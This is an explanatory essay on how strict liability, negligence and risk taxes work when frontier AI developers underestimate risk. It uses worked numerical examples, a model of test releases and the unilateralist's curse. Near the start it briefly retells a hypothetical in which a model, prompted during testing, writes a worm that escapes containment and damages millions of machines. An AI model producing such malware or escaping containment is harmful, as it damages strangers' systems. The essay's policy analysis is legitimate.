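# Why liability and risk taxes underperform when AI developers underestimate risk

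## How charging for harm is supposed to control risk

Liability and risk taxes both make a company pay for the harm its activities may do to other people. A liable company pays compensation after the harm has happened, while a company under a risk tax pays the state beforehand, in proportion to the harm the state expects. Economists developed the theory of both with pollution, car accidents and oil spills in mind. Lawyers and economists have since applied it to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to prevent it, and if the payment is right, nobody needs to tell the developer which precautions to take.

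### Harm to strangers

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a case in which a company's researchers, testing a new model, prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines around the world. Most owners of those machines never dealt with the company. Their loss is an external harm, meaning a loss that falls on people other than the developer and its customers.

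Customers can discourage a company from being careless more easily than strangers can. Shavell (2005) points out in his survey *Liability for Accidents* that if customers can see how risky a product is, they will pay less for a dangerous one, so the seller loses money by being careless even if no court intervenes. Strangers don't buy the product, so they can't put the same pressure on the seller. In principle they could pool their money and pay the company to be more careful, but they are numerous and seldom know in advance who will injure them. Without some charge for harm to strangers, a company that considers only its profits can therefore treat that harm as costing nothing.

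An AI developer makes two decisions that affect the risk to other people. The first is how much care to take, meaning any spending or restraint that lowers the chance of harm, such as testing, safeguards against misuse, and limits on who may use the system. The second is whether to engage in the activity at all, and how much. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separated these two decisions with the example of a motorist. Even a perfectly attentive motorist puts pedestrians at some risk with every mile, so the expected harm from a careful drive taken on a whim can exceed the drive's value to him. For an AI developer, the corresponding decision is whether to release a system. Even after thorough testing, the remaining danger may exceed the system's value.

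### Three kinds of charge

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the court's standard. Courts apply negligence to most accidents and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a court could conceivably treat developing the most powerful AI systems as such an activity, but they add that courts are reluctant to extend strict liability to more activities. Both rules belong to tort law, the largely judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan judged that tort law would largely govern the leading developers for as long as regulation in advance of harm stayed weak.

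The state charges a risk tax before any harm occurs, based on an estimate of expected harm, which is the chance of harm multiplied by its size. Economists call it a corrective tax, or a Pigouvian tax after A. C. Pigou, the economist who made such taxes prominent.

| Charge | When the developer pays | How much | Whose estimate of the chance of harm enters the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | After harm | The actual loss | Nobody's |
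| Negligence | After harm, if its care fell below the standard | The actual loss | The court's, in setting the standard |
| Risk tax | Before any harm | The expected loss | The state's |

The last column shows much of the appeal of strict liability. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) illustrates this with oil tankers. To tax tankers correctly, the state must estimate the risk of a spill, which depends on the strength of each hull and on the fisheries and beaches nearby. It can hold their owners liable by measuring only the damage from a spill that has happened. Negligence is more demanding still, since a court must observe the injurer's care and also work out what the best level of care would have been. But even under strict liability, the developer has to estimate the risk, because it must decide how much care to take before anything has gone wrong.

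### The accident model

The basic model has three quantities. Let x be what the developer spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident when it spends that much, and H the size of the harm. More care makes an accident less likely, though each further dollar helps less than the one before. Society bears the cost of the care and the expected harm, so it wants the lowest value of

x + p(x)H.

At the best level of care, the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of expected harm. Below that level, another dollar of care would prevent more than a dollar of that harm, and above it, the money would do more good elsewhere.

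Under strict liability, the developer pays x for certain and H with probability p(x), so its expected cost is x + p(x)H, the same total that society wants to minimize. An informed developer that minimizes its expected cost therefore chooses the level of care that is best for society. Shavell credits the proof to Brown (1973) and notes that the result still holds when care consists of many different precautions and when it reduces the size of the harm as well as its likelihood. It also covers precautions that no court could check, such as how often a driver glances in the mirror, because the injurer pays for the consequences of skipping them.

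The same charge also affects whether the developer goes ahead at all. Society gains from an activity only if its value exceeds the cost of care plus the expected harm that remains. Under strict liability the developer bears both costs, so it goes ahead in exactly those cases.

### A developer with a $100 billion risk

Suppose that a developer's system could cause a single catastrophe that would cost outsiders $100 billion, and that the chance of this in any year is 0.04/x, with x in billions of dollars a year. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on care then faces a 4% chance of catastrophe, and doubling the spending halves the chance. (The formula makes sense only for spending above $0.04 billion, the point at which the chance reaches 100%.)

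| Care ($bn a year) | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm ($bn a year) | Total cost ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2% | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1% | 1 | 5 |

The total cost is x + 4/x. Its slope is 1 − 4/x², which is zero at x = 2, so the best level of care costs $2 billion a year. At that level, the yearly risk of catastrophe is still 2%, the expected harm is $2 billion and the total cost is $4 billion. Lowering the risk further would cost more than it saved. Release is worthwhile only if the system's yearly value exceeds $4 billion. A strictly liable developer whose system is worth $3 billion a year would not release it, because it would expect to lose $1 billion by doing so.

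These numbers are illustrative and describe no actual company. They also rest on the assumption that private and social value are equal, meaning that the developer earns everything the system is worth to society. Ramakrishnan doubts that this holds for real AI models, whose benefits spread well beyond the people who pay for them, and this doubt is one of his main reasons for preferring negligence. If a system earned its developer $3 billion a year but was worth $6 billion to society, strict liability would keep it off the market even though society stood to gain a net $2 billion a year from it. Assuming equal value excludes this problem, so any mistake about release in the example comes from a mistake about risk.

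Suppose that under negligence the court sets its standard of care at the best level, $2 billion. A developer that spends this much owes nothing even if the catastrophe comes. Spending only $1 billion would save it $1 billion but expose it to an expected liability of $4 billion, so it meets the standard and takes the right amount of care. But it will also release the system worth $3 billion, because its whole cost is $2 billion and outsiders bear the remaining expected harm. It gains $1 billion, outsiders lose $2 billion on average, and society is worse off by $1 billion. Shavell reached the same result for careful motorists, who drive too many miles.

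Lawyers disagree about whether the result carries over to AI. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, has argued that negligence concerns particular precautions and cannot cover the decision to undertake a dangerous activity. Ramakrishnan replies that a court could just as naturally treat releasing a dangerous model as a failure to take care. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania judgment under which a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If courts applied that reasoning to AI, negligence could stop the $3 billion release too. But they would have to weigh the system's value against its remaining danger, which strict liability does not require.

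A risk tax leads the developer to decide as society would wish when the state knows p(x) and can see how much care the developer takes. The tax is then $4 billion divided by x, so a developer that spends $2 billion on care pays another $2 billion in tax, for a total of $4 billion. If the tax cannot vary with care, perhaps because precautions are costly to verify or are taken after the tax is assessed, the developer owes the same amount whether it is careful or not. In Shavell's model of this case, it takes no precautions, though a tax set for that higher level of danger still leads it to choose the right amount of the activity. He concludes that taxes suit harms such as air pollution, where one ton does about as much damage as another, and that liability suits accidents, where much depends on precautions.

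### What the result depends on

The case for strict liability assumes that private and social value are equal. It also assumes that the developer cares only about average outcomes, is certain it will have to pay for any harm it causes, is able to pay, and knows p(x).

A developer is judgment-proof to the extent that it cannot pay the damages a court could award, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. If the developer in the example has assets of $25 billion, a quarter of the possible harm, its expected bill falls to x + 1/x, ignoring that spending on care also reduces the assets it has left to lose. It then spends $1 billion on care instead of $2 billion, and the risk doubles to 4%.

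Ramakrishnan gives a starker case, with a possible harm of $200 billion and a developer worth $5 billion. A basic safety programme costing $10 million cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, an advanced one costing $50 million cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costing $200 million cuts it to 0.1%. Society's total expected cost is lowest with the comprehensive programme, at $400 million. Under strict liability, the developer's own expected cost is lowest with the basic one, at $60 million, because it can never lose more than its $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would do better here, because a developer that takes more care improves its chance of owing nothing. On his figures, this holds for the advanced programme, which costs less than the $60 million the developer would expect to lose with the basic one, but not for the comprehensive programme, which costs more than three times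 that amount. A risk tax copes better with limited assets. In the $100 billion example, a company that could never pay $100 billion at once may well manage $2 billion every year.

Injurers also escape liability when nobody traces the harm to them or nobody sues. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. If the developer in the example expected to pay in only half the cases, it would spend about $1.4 billion on care and run a risk of about 2.8%. Doubling the damages to $200 billion would restore the right incentive, but only if the developer could pay that much. Shavell finds that where injurers sometimes escape suit, the state should still impose liability in full and use a tax only to make up for the liability they escape.

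A developer that has ample funds and cannot avoid being held responsible would meet both of these conditions, but it would still use its own estimate of p(x) to choose its level of care and decide whether to release. For a technology with little history of accidents, that estimate may be far from the truth. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), differences of opinion about risk are enough to make Pigouvian taxes miss the best outcome, partly because the regulator cannot observe what developers expect. The next question is how a developer behaves when it must pay in full and is able to, but underestimates p(x).

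## Why full liability leaves a gap when the developer underestimates risk

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm that actually happens, but it decides how much care to take based on the harm it expects. Here p(x) now stands for the reference estimate of the probability of harm, to which we compare the developer's own estimate. The developer's estimate is θp(x), where θ is its belief ratio, so a developer with θ below 1 underestimates the risk. The derivation assumes that the reference estimate is correct, which someone would have to show in practice.

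### Too little care

The developer minimizes

x + θp(x)H,

while society still wants the lowest value of x + p(x)H. The developer stops spending on care when another dollar would prevent only one dollar of the harm it expects. At that point, the dollar would really prevent 1/θ dollars of harm. With θ = 1/4, the developer turns down precautions that would save society up to four dollars for every dollar they cost. The shortfall in care that remains even though the developer pays for all harm is the residual gap.

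In the $100 billion example, the developer believes its total cost is x + 4θ/x. This cost is lowest where its slope, 1 − 4θ/x², is zero, which is at x = 2√θ. The developer therefore spends only √θ times the best level of $2 billion on care.

| Belief ratio θ | Care ($bn a year) | Chance of catastrophe the developer believes in | Actual chance | Total cost the developer expects ($bn a year) | Actual total cost ($bn a year) |
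|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2% | 2% | 4 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 1.4 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1% | 4% | 2 | 5 |
| 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 8% | 1 | 8.5 |
| 1/100 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 20% | 0.4 | 20.2 |

Small errors do little damage here because, near the best level of care, the last dollars spent prevent little more harm than they cost. A developer that estimates the risk at half its true level raises society's total cost by only 6%, but one that underestimates it by a factor of 100 raises the cost fivefold. Liability is hardly adequate in the last row of the table, but it does some good in every row. Without it, the developer would have no financial reason to spend anything on the safety of strangers.

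The square root comes from the formula chosen for p(x), but the developer will take too little care under any formula in which each further dollar helps less than the one before, provided that it understates the risk by the same proportion at every level of care. Suppose instead that it puts the risk one percentage point too low whatever it spends, so that it believes the chance is 0.04/x − 0.01. It still spends $2 billion, because it is right about how much each extra dollar reduces the risk, but it thinks the remaining risk is 1% when it is 2%. Its spending on care depends on how much it thinks precautions reduce the risk, while its decision to release depends on how much risk it thinks is left. A developer that wrongly believes a few cheap safeguards have removed nearly all the danger will therefore spend too little on care and be too willing to release.

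### Too many releases

The developer with θ = 1/4 expects its system to cost it $2 billion a year, $1 billion for care and $1 billion in expected damages. It therefore launches any system worth more than $2 billion a year, including the $3 billion one that an informed developer under strict liability would have kept off the market. At the level of care the developer takes, the actual cost is $5 billion a year, so society loses $2 billion a year from the $3 billion system. Releasing that system would have lost $1 billion a year even with the best care, and the developer's insufficient care adds the other $1 billion.

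The two errors interact. For example, releasing a system worth $4.5 billion a year would leave society $0.5 billion better off with the best care, but $0.5 billion worse off with the care this developer takes.

If the developer can pay the damages, it bears the loss. It earns $3 billion a year, spends $1 billion on care and owes an average of $4 billion a year in damages, which compensate the victims. Unlike the careful developer in the earlier negligence example, which gained from a harmful release at the expense of outsiders, this developer is making a bad investment without knowing it. However, money is poor compensation when the harm includes deaths.

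Experience will not soon correct the developer's estimate either. If the true risk is 4% a year, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 66%. If the risk were 1%, as the developer believes, the chance would be about 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore make the developer more confident in its mistaken estimate. The large liability bill that would lead it to revise the estimate comes only after the harm.

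### A model of AI release

Guerreiro and colleagues derive a similar gap in a model designed for AI, in which the developer chooses how many people may use its system rather than how much to spend on care. The model has a monopoly developer, N households, and a planner whose view of the risk represents society's. It covers two periods, the short run and the long run.

In each period, the developer sets a price and sells the system to μ households. A household that buys it benefits but may also be harmed by its own use, for instance if the system manipulates it into bad decisions. Every household, whether or not it uses the system, also suffers an external harm of φ²μ, which grows with the number of users. Here φ measures how far the system's external effects depart from harmless ones, and it is squared because a departure in either direction does damage. The total external harm to all N households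 is Nφ²μ. The variable χ is 1 if the developer bears the same external harm as a household and 0 if it bears none.

Nobody knows φ at the start. In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or begin with a limited test release, which lets it learn about harm from a restricted group of users before a wider release. Economists call this limited release beta testing, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. A larger test is more likely to produce information. If information arrives, everybody sees it and revises their estimate of the harm, though some uncertainty remains. The developer then decides whether to sell to everyone in the second period or withdraw the system.

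E^s(φ²) is the value of φ² that society expects, and E^d(φ²) is the value that the developer expects. The model assumes that the developer is optimistic, so E^d(φ²) is never above E^s(φ²). The developer also expects test results to leave society no more worried than before. Neither side revises its initial view merely because it learns that the other disagrees.

The developer's beliefs about risk matter only for external harm. When a system may hurt its own users, the price they will pay depends on how much harm they expect, and the developer must accept that price even if it thinks their worry is foolish. External harm does not affect the price, because households suffer it whether or not they buy the system. If the developer bears any of that harm, or must pay damages for it, its own estimate of the harm determines how widely it releases the system.

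Now suppose that the developer must pay for all the external harm that households actually suffer, a payment of Nφ²μ apart from a random disturbance that averages zero in the first period. If society and the developer share the same beliefs, this payment makes the developer's expected gain equal to social welfare minus the households' ordinary income, which the developer can't affect. It therefore tests, releases and withdraws exactly as the planner would. When their beliefs differ, the developer's objective in each period contains an additional term:

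(N + χ)[E^s(φ²) − E^d(φ²)]μ.

The square bracket is the harm per user to each affected party that society expects beyond what the developer expects. N + χ is the number of affected parties, including the developer if it is exposed, and μ is the number of users. The developer sees the whole term as extra profit on every user it adds, so it releases systems that the planner would hold back. If it expects no external harm, it is always willing to release, because it expects to pay nothing even under full liability.

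The same quantity appears in another form in the $100 billion example. With θ = 1/4, the developer expects only $1 billion of the true $4 billion of harm, so it thinks its project costs $2 billion when it actually costs $5 billion. The $3 billion difference is the harm it overlooks.

An optimistic developer also tests on more people than the planner would, because it underestimates the harm from a test and overestimates the chance that the results will justify a profitable release. In the model, the size of the test is quite sensitive to this error. Under one plausible assumption about how quickly tests produce information, a developer that overestimates the ratio of a test's benefits to its harms by a factor of two enrols four times as many users, up to the number at which the test is sure to be informative.

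This result depends on measuring welfare by the planner's beliefs. If the planner has overestimated the danger, the additional term measures the planner's error and would prevent good releases.

### Earlier work on optimistic injurers

Researchers in law and economics studied misjudged risk before they turned to AI. In *Probability Errors* (2004), Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, added errors about probability to the standard accident model. He showed that an optimistic injurer may take too little care under strict liability, but that a moderate error may do no harm under negligence, because an injurer that meets the court's standard escapes all liability. In the running example, a developer with θ = 1/2 spends $1.4 billion on care under strict liability. Under negligence with a standard of $2 billion, it can spend $2 billion and owe nothing, or spend less and face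 a total cost that it estimates at $2.8 billion or more. It therefore meets the standard despite its optimism. *Efficient liability law*, a paper on injurers and victims who disagree about the chance of harm, similarly finds that precaution depends mostly on the injurer's view of the risk under strict liability and on the victim's view under negligence.

In *A Unilateral Accident Model under Ambiguity* (2007), Joshua Teitelbaum studied an injurer that lacks confidence in any single probability, a condition economists call ambiguity. An optimistic injurer gives extra weight to the best possible outcome, and a pessimistic one to the worst. Teitelbaum found that neither strict liability nor negligence generally produces the right amount of care. As ambiguity grows, optimists generally take less care and pessimists take more, though ambiguity affects care less under negligence than under strict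 liability. This model may describe AI developers more closely than a fixed θ does, because there is no firm probability to start from when a technology has had few accidents. If so, two developers with the same evidence could respond to the same liability in opposite ways.

Parisi and Luppi (2009), in *Beyond Liability*, start from the psychological finding that people think risks are less likely to materialize for themselves than for others. People with this bias respond too weakly to the threat of liability even when they have accurate statistics. A developer with this bias could accept that similar companies run a 4% risk each year and still put its own risk at 1%. Publishing better figures for the industry would then do little to close the gap.

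Luppi and Parisi (2013), in *Optimal Liability for Optimistic Tortfeasors*, combine this "better-than-average effect" with a "blind spot bias", which keeps people from fully correcting their own misperceptions. (A tortfeasor is someone who commits a wrong for which the victim can sue.) In their model, both injurers and victims can be optimistic, and the best response is sometimes to "forgive" optimism by shielding the biased party from liability. In the journal version (Luppi and Parisi, 2016), they also compare two rules for careless victims. Under contributory negligence, careless victims recover nothing, and under comparative negligence they recover part of the loss. Traditional theory treats the two rules as equally good at inducing care, but Luppi and Parisi prefer comparative negligence when the parties are optimistic. *Forgiving Overconfidence in Tort Law* also argues for forgiveness,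 starting from people who overestimate their own ability.

The diagnosis applies to AI better than the remedy does. Rules for careless victims matter in accidents that both sides could have prevented, such as a collision between a car and a cyclist. Computer owners can install security updates, but potential victims can do little to protect themselves against most of what a $100 billion catastrophe might involve. Forgiving the developer's optimism would therefore remove its incentive to take care without giving that incentive to anyone better able to prevent the harm. The psychological research is also about individuals, whereas a company's committees and safety staff may temper its leaders' optimism, or its culture may amplify it. Whether AI developers actually underestimate the danger is a separate empirical question.

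### Indifference, error and inability to pay

Liability corrects for a developer's indifference to other people by making their losses its own. Under full liability, a completely selfish developer that knows the risk and can pay spends $2 billion on care. A completely unselfish developer weighs harm to strangers as heavily as its own costs, but if it underestimates the risk, with a belief ratio of 1/4, it minimizes x + θp(x)H and spends only $1 billion, even without liability. Making it liable would not close the residual gap, because it already counts all the harm it can foresee.

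Inability to pay is a different problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) was the first paper to analyse it formally. In one of its examples, an electric utility with assets of $100 million is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility could pay at most $100 million, so it may build a plant it should not build and then invest too little in safety.

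In Shavell's model, an injurer with very few assets takes no care under strict liability. Above that level, its care rises with its assets. Under negligence, the injurer starts taking proper care while its assets are still smaller than the harm, for the same reason as Posner's moderate optimist.

None of this depends on a mistake about risk. In an extension of Guerreiro and colleagues' model, everyone agrees about the risk, but the developer cannot pay more in any period than it earned from sales in that period. Payments for actual harm again fail to produce the best outcome, this time because the developer disregards damage above the limit.

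In the running example, inability to pay and underestimation can lead to identical behaviour:

| Developer under strict liability | Care ($bn a year) | Actual chance of catastrophe | Total cost the developer expects ($bn a year) | Total cost to society ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs, can pay $100bn | 2 | 2% | 4 | 4 |
| θ = 1/4, can pay $100bn | 1 | 4% | 2 | 5 |
| Accurate beliefs, assets of $25bn | 1 | 4% | 2 | 5 |
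| θ = 1/4, assets of $25bn | 0.5 | 8% | 1 | 8.5 |

A developer that knows the risk but could pay for only a quarter of the harm acts just like one that thinks the risk is a quarter of its true size. Both spend $1 billion on care, and both would release any system worth more than $2 billion a year. An observer couldn't tell them apart from their spending and releases, yet they need different remedies. More capital would correct the behaviour of the developer that knows the risk, because it would have more to lose, but wouldn't change the behaviour of the developer that underestimates it, which already expects to pay in full. Higher damages might influence the developer that underestimates the risk, but would have no effect on one that already stands to lose everything.

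A developer that expects to pay only a quarter of the damages, and also thinks the yearly risk is 2% when it is 8%, counts only a sixteenth of the expected harm. Its spending on safety scales with the square root of the harm it counts, so it spends a quarter of the best amount.

The table follows Shavell in assuming that care costs effort rather than money, so taking care does not reduce what the injurer has left to lose. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, draws attention to this assumption when comparing strict liability with negligence. AI developers pay for much of their care with money, but accounting for this does not change the developer's best choice in this example. If the developer pays for care out of its $25 billion, an accident can take only 25 − x from it, and its expected cost becomes x + (0.04/x)(25 − x), or x + 1/x − 0.04. The subtracted 0.04 is the same at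 every level of care, so the developer still does best by spending $1 billion. With another formula for p(x), the best level of care could change.

### Why the developer that acts may be an optimist

When the example has several developers instead of one, the industry's average belief can be accurate while the companies that release are the ones that underestimate the risk. A strictly liable developer expects a total cost of 4√θ billion dollars a year, so it releases the $3 billion system if its belief ratio is below 9/16. Suppose that five companies could each build such a system, and that their belief ratios are 0.25, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.75, which average exactly 1. Four of the companies expect to lose money and hold back. The company with a ratio of 0.25 releases its system, and it would also take the least care of the five.

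An overestimate of risk is less likely than an underestimate to affect what reaches the market, because it takes only one company to release a system. If the system were worth $5 billion a year, society would want it released with proper care. The company with a ratio of 1.75 would expect a cost of $5.3 billion and decline to release it, but other companies would release it instead.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this general pattern the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When each of several agents can take a step that would significantly affect the others, and each relies on its own judgment about whether to act, someone takes the step more often than is best. This happens even if all the agents want only the common good. At its best, liability makes a selfish company weigh harm to strangers as an altruist would,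 so it does not remove the curse.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) introduces the idea through the "winner's curse" at auctions. The winning bidder valued the item more highly than anyone else did, and so may well have paid too much. Similarly, a company that releases a system its rivals have held back has judged the release more favourably than they did, and their restraint is some evidence that it has missed something.

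The effect grows with the number of developers. If each of five developers has an independent 30% chance of judging an unsafe model to be safe, the chance that at least one releases an unsafe model is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. With ten developers, it is about 97%. These figures depend heavily on independence, and developers that use the same safety tests, read the same research and hire from the same pool of people will tend to make the same mistakes. If they were always right or wrong together, the chance would stay at 30% however many there were. For five developers that share some of their evidence, the true figure is probably between 30% and 83%.

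As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage agents from acting alone. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support such a principle and notes that the principle's proponents concede this. People who acted against the prevailing opinion have sometimes been right, and a rule that stopped every optimist would have stopped them too. The objection is strongest where an outsider can undo a mistaken step or where the harm is small. In the running example, the developer that acts alone puts other people at risk of a $100 billion loss, and its willingness to pay for that loss does not show that it has judged the probability correctly.

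## When a risk tax has the same defect and when it does not

Under liability, only the developer has to estimate the risk before harm occurs. The developer pays a risk tax in advance, so someone has to estimate the risk to set the amount. When a developer underestimates risk, whether the tax works depends largely on whose estimate is used.

### Whose estimate sets the charge

The state could base the tax on the developer's own report of the risk. In the $100 billion example, a developer with a belief ratio of 1/4 that reports honestly would owe $1 billion divided by x instead of $4 billion divided by x, so it would spend $1 billion on care, just as it does under liability. The result is worse in one respect, because the developer owes only $1 billion a year in tax instead of the average of $4 billion a year it would eventually pay under liability. It therefore makes a real profit of $1 billion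 a year on the $3 billion system while society loses $2 billion. It could also cut its bill by reporting a risk even lower than it believes.

Alternatively, a regulator could estimate the risk itself and vary the tax with the care it observes. If the regulator uses the reference estimate, the developer minimizes x + 4/x, which does not depend on its belief ratio. The developer may think the regulator's estimate is far too high, but raising care from $1 billion to $2 billion still cuts its tax from $4 billion to $2 billion. It therefore spends $2 billion, the best amount, and keeps the $3 billion system off the market. As long as the regulator's estimate is roughly right, such a tax removes most of the gap that liability leaves.

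This calculation assumes that the tax replaces liability. If the developer also owed damages, it would count the full harm in its tax and another quarter of it in expected damages, and would spend about $2.2 billion. An informed developer would count the full harm twice and spend $2.8 billion. The regulator could reduce the tax to the harm that the developer overlooks, $3 billion divided by x, but it would then need to know the developer's belief ratio as well as the risk. Abolishing liability avoids that problem, but the developer would then have no financial reason to take any precaution that the regulator cannot observe.

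A third option is to tax something easy to count that roughly stands in for risk, such as the computing power used to train a model. Suppose the state keeps liability and adds a flat charge of $3 billion a year for each system, equal to the harm that a developer with θ = 1/4 overlooks. The charge is the same at every level of care, so the developer still spends $1 billion on care. But it now expects a total cost of $5 billion, so it releases only systems worth more than that. The charge stops the $3 billion system, but it also stops a $4.5 billion system that would have benefited society if the developer had taken proper care. A flat charge for each training run likewise affects whether the developer launches a system, but not how much care it takes.

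| Charge on a developer with θ = 1/4 | Care ($bn a year) | Actual chance of catastrophe | Developer releases systems worth more than ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | 1 | 4% | 2 |
| Tax on the developer's honest report | 1 | 4% | 2 |
| Tax on the regulator's estimate, varying with care | 2 | 2% | 4 |
| Strict liability plus a flat charge of $3bn | 1 | 4% | 5 |

A discount for care would improve the flat charge. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) mention credits for companies that meet safety benchmarks, but warn that credits are harder to enforce and invite gaming. In the example, the developer believes that spending $2 billion on care instead of $1 billion would raise its total cost by $0.5 billion, so a credit of more than $0.5 billion would persuade it to spend the $2 billion. A credit of slightly more than $2 billion would persuade even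 a developer that thought the risk was zero. The regulator would need to know which precautions deserve the credit, but not what the developer believes about the risk.

Insurance premiums are also charges for risk, with a private underwriter making the estimate.

### The developer's own loss

A catastrophe would probably hurt the developer too, through lost customers and a lower market value. A tax on external harm does not cover this loss, which an optimistic developer also underestimates.

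Suppose that the developer stands to lose $20 billion of its own, in addition to the $100 billion in harm to outsiders. Society's total cost is then x + 4.8/x, which is lowest when the developer spends √4.8, or $2.19 billion, on care. Under a tax on external harm, the developer with θ = 1/4 counts the expected harm to outsiders in full, because the tax is based on the regulator's risk estimate. It still counts only a quarter of its own expected loss, so it minimizes x + 4.2/x and spends $2.05 billion. Under liability alone, it counts only a quarter of both expected losses and spends $1.10 billion.

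The remaining shortfall in care costs society only about $10 million a year, compared with $1.1 billion a year under liability. The losses from release decisions can be larger. The developer expects a total cost of $4.10 billion, but the true cost is $4.39 billion, so it will release some systems that cause a net loss to society of up to $0.3 billion a year. These errors grow with the developer's own stake. If it had $100 billion of its own to lose, the best level of spending on care would be $2.83 billion, but the tax on external harm would raise that spending to only $2.24 billion.

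### Correcting the tax for what the developer believes

Guerreiro and colleagues work out the taxes that would make an optimistic developer choose exactly as the planner would. Their tax starts with NE^s(φ²)μ, the external harm to households on society's estimate. In the second period, when the developer decides whether to sell to everyone, its remaining error concerns its own exposure to the harm, so the regulator adds

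χ[E^s(φ²) − E^d(φ²)]μ.

The equivalent in the running example is a further charge of $0.6 billion divided by x, which covers the three quarters of the developer's own expected loss that it overlooks. With this charge added, the developer spends the full $2.19 billion on care.

In the model, the correction is tiny. The developer is at most as exposed as a single household, so in a country of 100 million households the correction is at most one hundred-millionth of the basic tax. A real developer whose whole market value is at stake would be far more exposed.

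The first period needs a further correction, because an optimistic developer expects too much from a limited test release and enrols too many users. The regulator therefore adds

[β/(1 − β)]π(μ₁)N(E^d[S] − E^s[S]).

Here β is the weight on the long run, and π(μ₁) is the chance that a test on μ₁ users produces information. S is society's gain per user from a second-period release, or zero if the results are bad enough to justify withdrawal. The two sides agree on which results would justify a release, because taxes have already aligned their release decisions, but they disagree about how likely those results are.

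Suppose a test of a given size has a 50% chance of producing information, a system that passes is worth $10 billion to society, and the short and long run count equally. If society thinks a system has a 20% chance of passing an informative test, the information the test may produce is worth $1 billion. A developer that puts the chance at 60% values it at $3 billion. The extra tax on the test is the $2 billion difference. This correction applies even if a catastrophe would cost the developer nothing, so a tax equal to the regulator's estimate of the harm is too low for test releases.

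With both corrections, the developer tests, releases and withdraws exactly as the planner would. But the regulator must know what the developer believes, and because the tax rises with the developer's optimism, the developer has a reason to feign pessimism when asked. In the example with the $20 billion loss, an honest developer would expect a total cost of $4.38 billion a year, while one that falsely claimed to share the regulator's view would expect $4.10 billion, almost $0.3 billion less. Under a tax on reported risk, the developer instead gains by claiming that its system is safer than it believes.

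In a 2024 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues called taxes on expected harm effective when a developer has limited funds, but they qualify this in the 2026 version. If sales revenue limits what the developer can pay and everyone agrees about the risk, the tax still works in the second period, because it exceeds revenue only when the system's expected harm is so high that the developer ought to withdraw it. In the first period, however, the limit makes dangerous tests too cheap, so the developer runs them on too many people.

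### The best tax when beliefs are hidden

If the regulator cannot learn what the developer believes, it must choose a single per-user tax rate for all developers, from those that share society's view to those that expect no external harm. Guerreiro and colleagues work out the best such rate for each period.

In the second period, the tax rate is zero if society expects the system to do more good than harm. No developer in the model is more worried than society, so all of them release it. If society expects more harm than good, the rate equals the full price of the system. The developer would earn nothing from a release, so it withdraws the system whatever it believes. (A developer with no exposure of its own would be indifferent, but the model assumes that it withdraws too.) Such a tax amounts to a ban, because the regulator decides whether the release should happen instead of leaving the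 developer to weigh a price for risk against the benefits.

No equally simple tax works for a risky test in the first period, when the regulator wants a test of a particular size rather than a full test or none. The best single rate balances the value of testing against its harm on average, giving more weight to the developers that respond most to the tax. At that rate, the most optimistic developers still test on too many people, and those closest to society's view test on too few.

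Guerreiro and colleagues' conclusion that taxes miss the best outcome when beliefs are hidden therefore comes from the testing stage. It also depends on limiting the regulator to a constant rate per user. In an appendix, they describe a tax that reaches the best outcome by charging nothing if the developer serves exactly the right number of users and confiscating the developer's revenue otherwise. But this tax amounts to a limit on the number of users, and the regulator must calculate that number itself.

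### Why another model favours taxes

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024, published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2025) is more favourable to taxes. In its model, scientists improve two rival technologies, and companies across the economy choose which one to adopt. Either technology may prove harmful, and the main model assumes that society can learn this only through use. Gans shows that if each technology's provider pays a tax equal to that technology's expected harm, companies adopt the technologies as a planner would wish and scientists divide their efforts correctly between them. The proof uses a particular formula for the chance that research succeeds, which removes an unrelated distortion in scientists' choice of projects.

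Gans's model differs mainly in that everyone starts with the same probability of harm, so the regulator has no differences of belief to correct. His tax is also easier to design because the harm falls entirely on outsiders and nobody chooses the size of a test in the hope of later profit. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the developer's beliefs interfere with the tax through the harm it bears itself and the later profit it hopes to gain from a test. Neither applies in Gans's model, so a provider that thought the regulator overestimated the risk would still face the right tax and, it seems, make the right choice.

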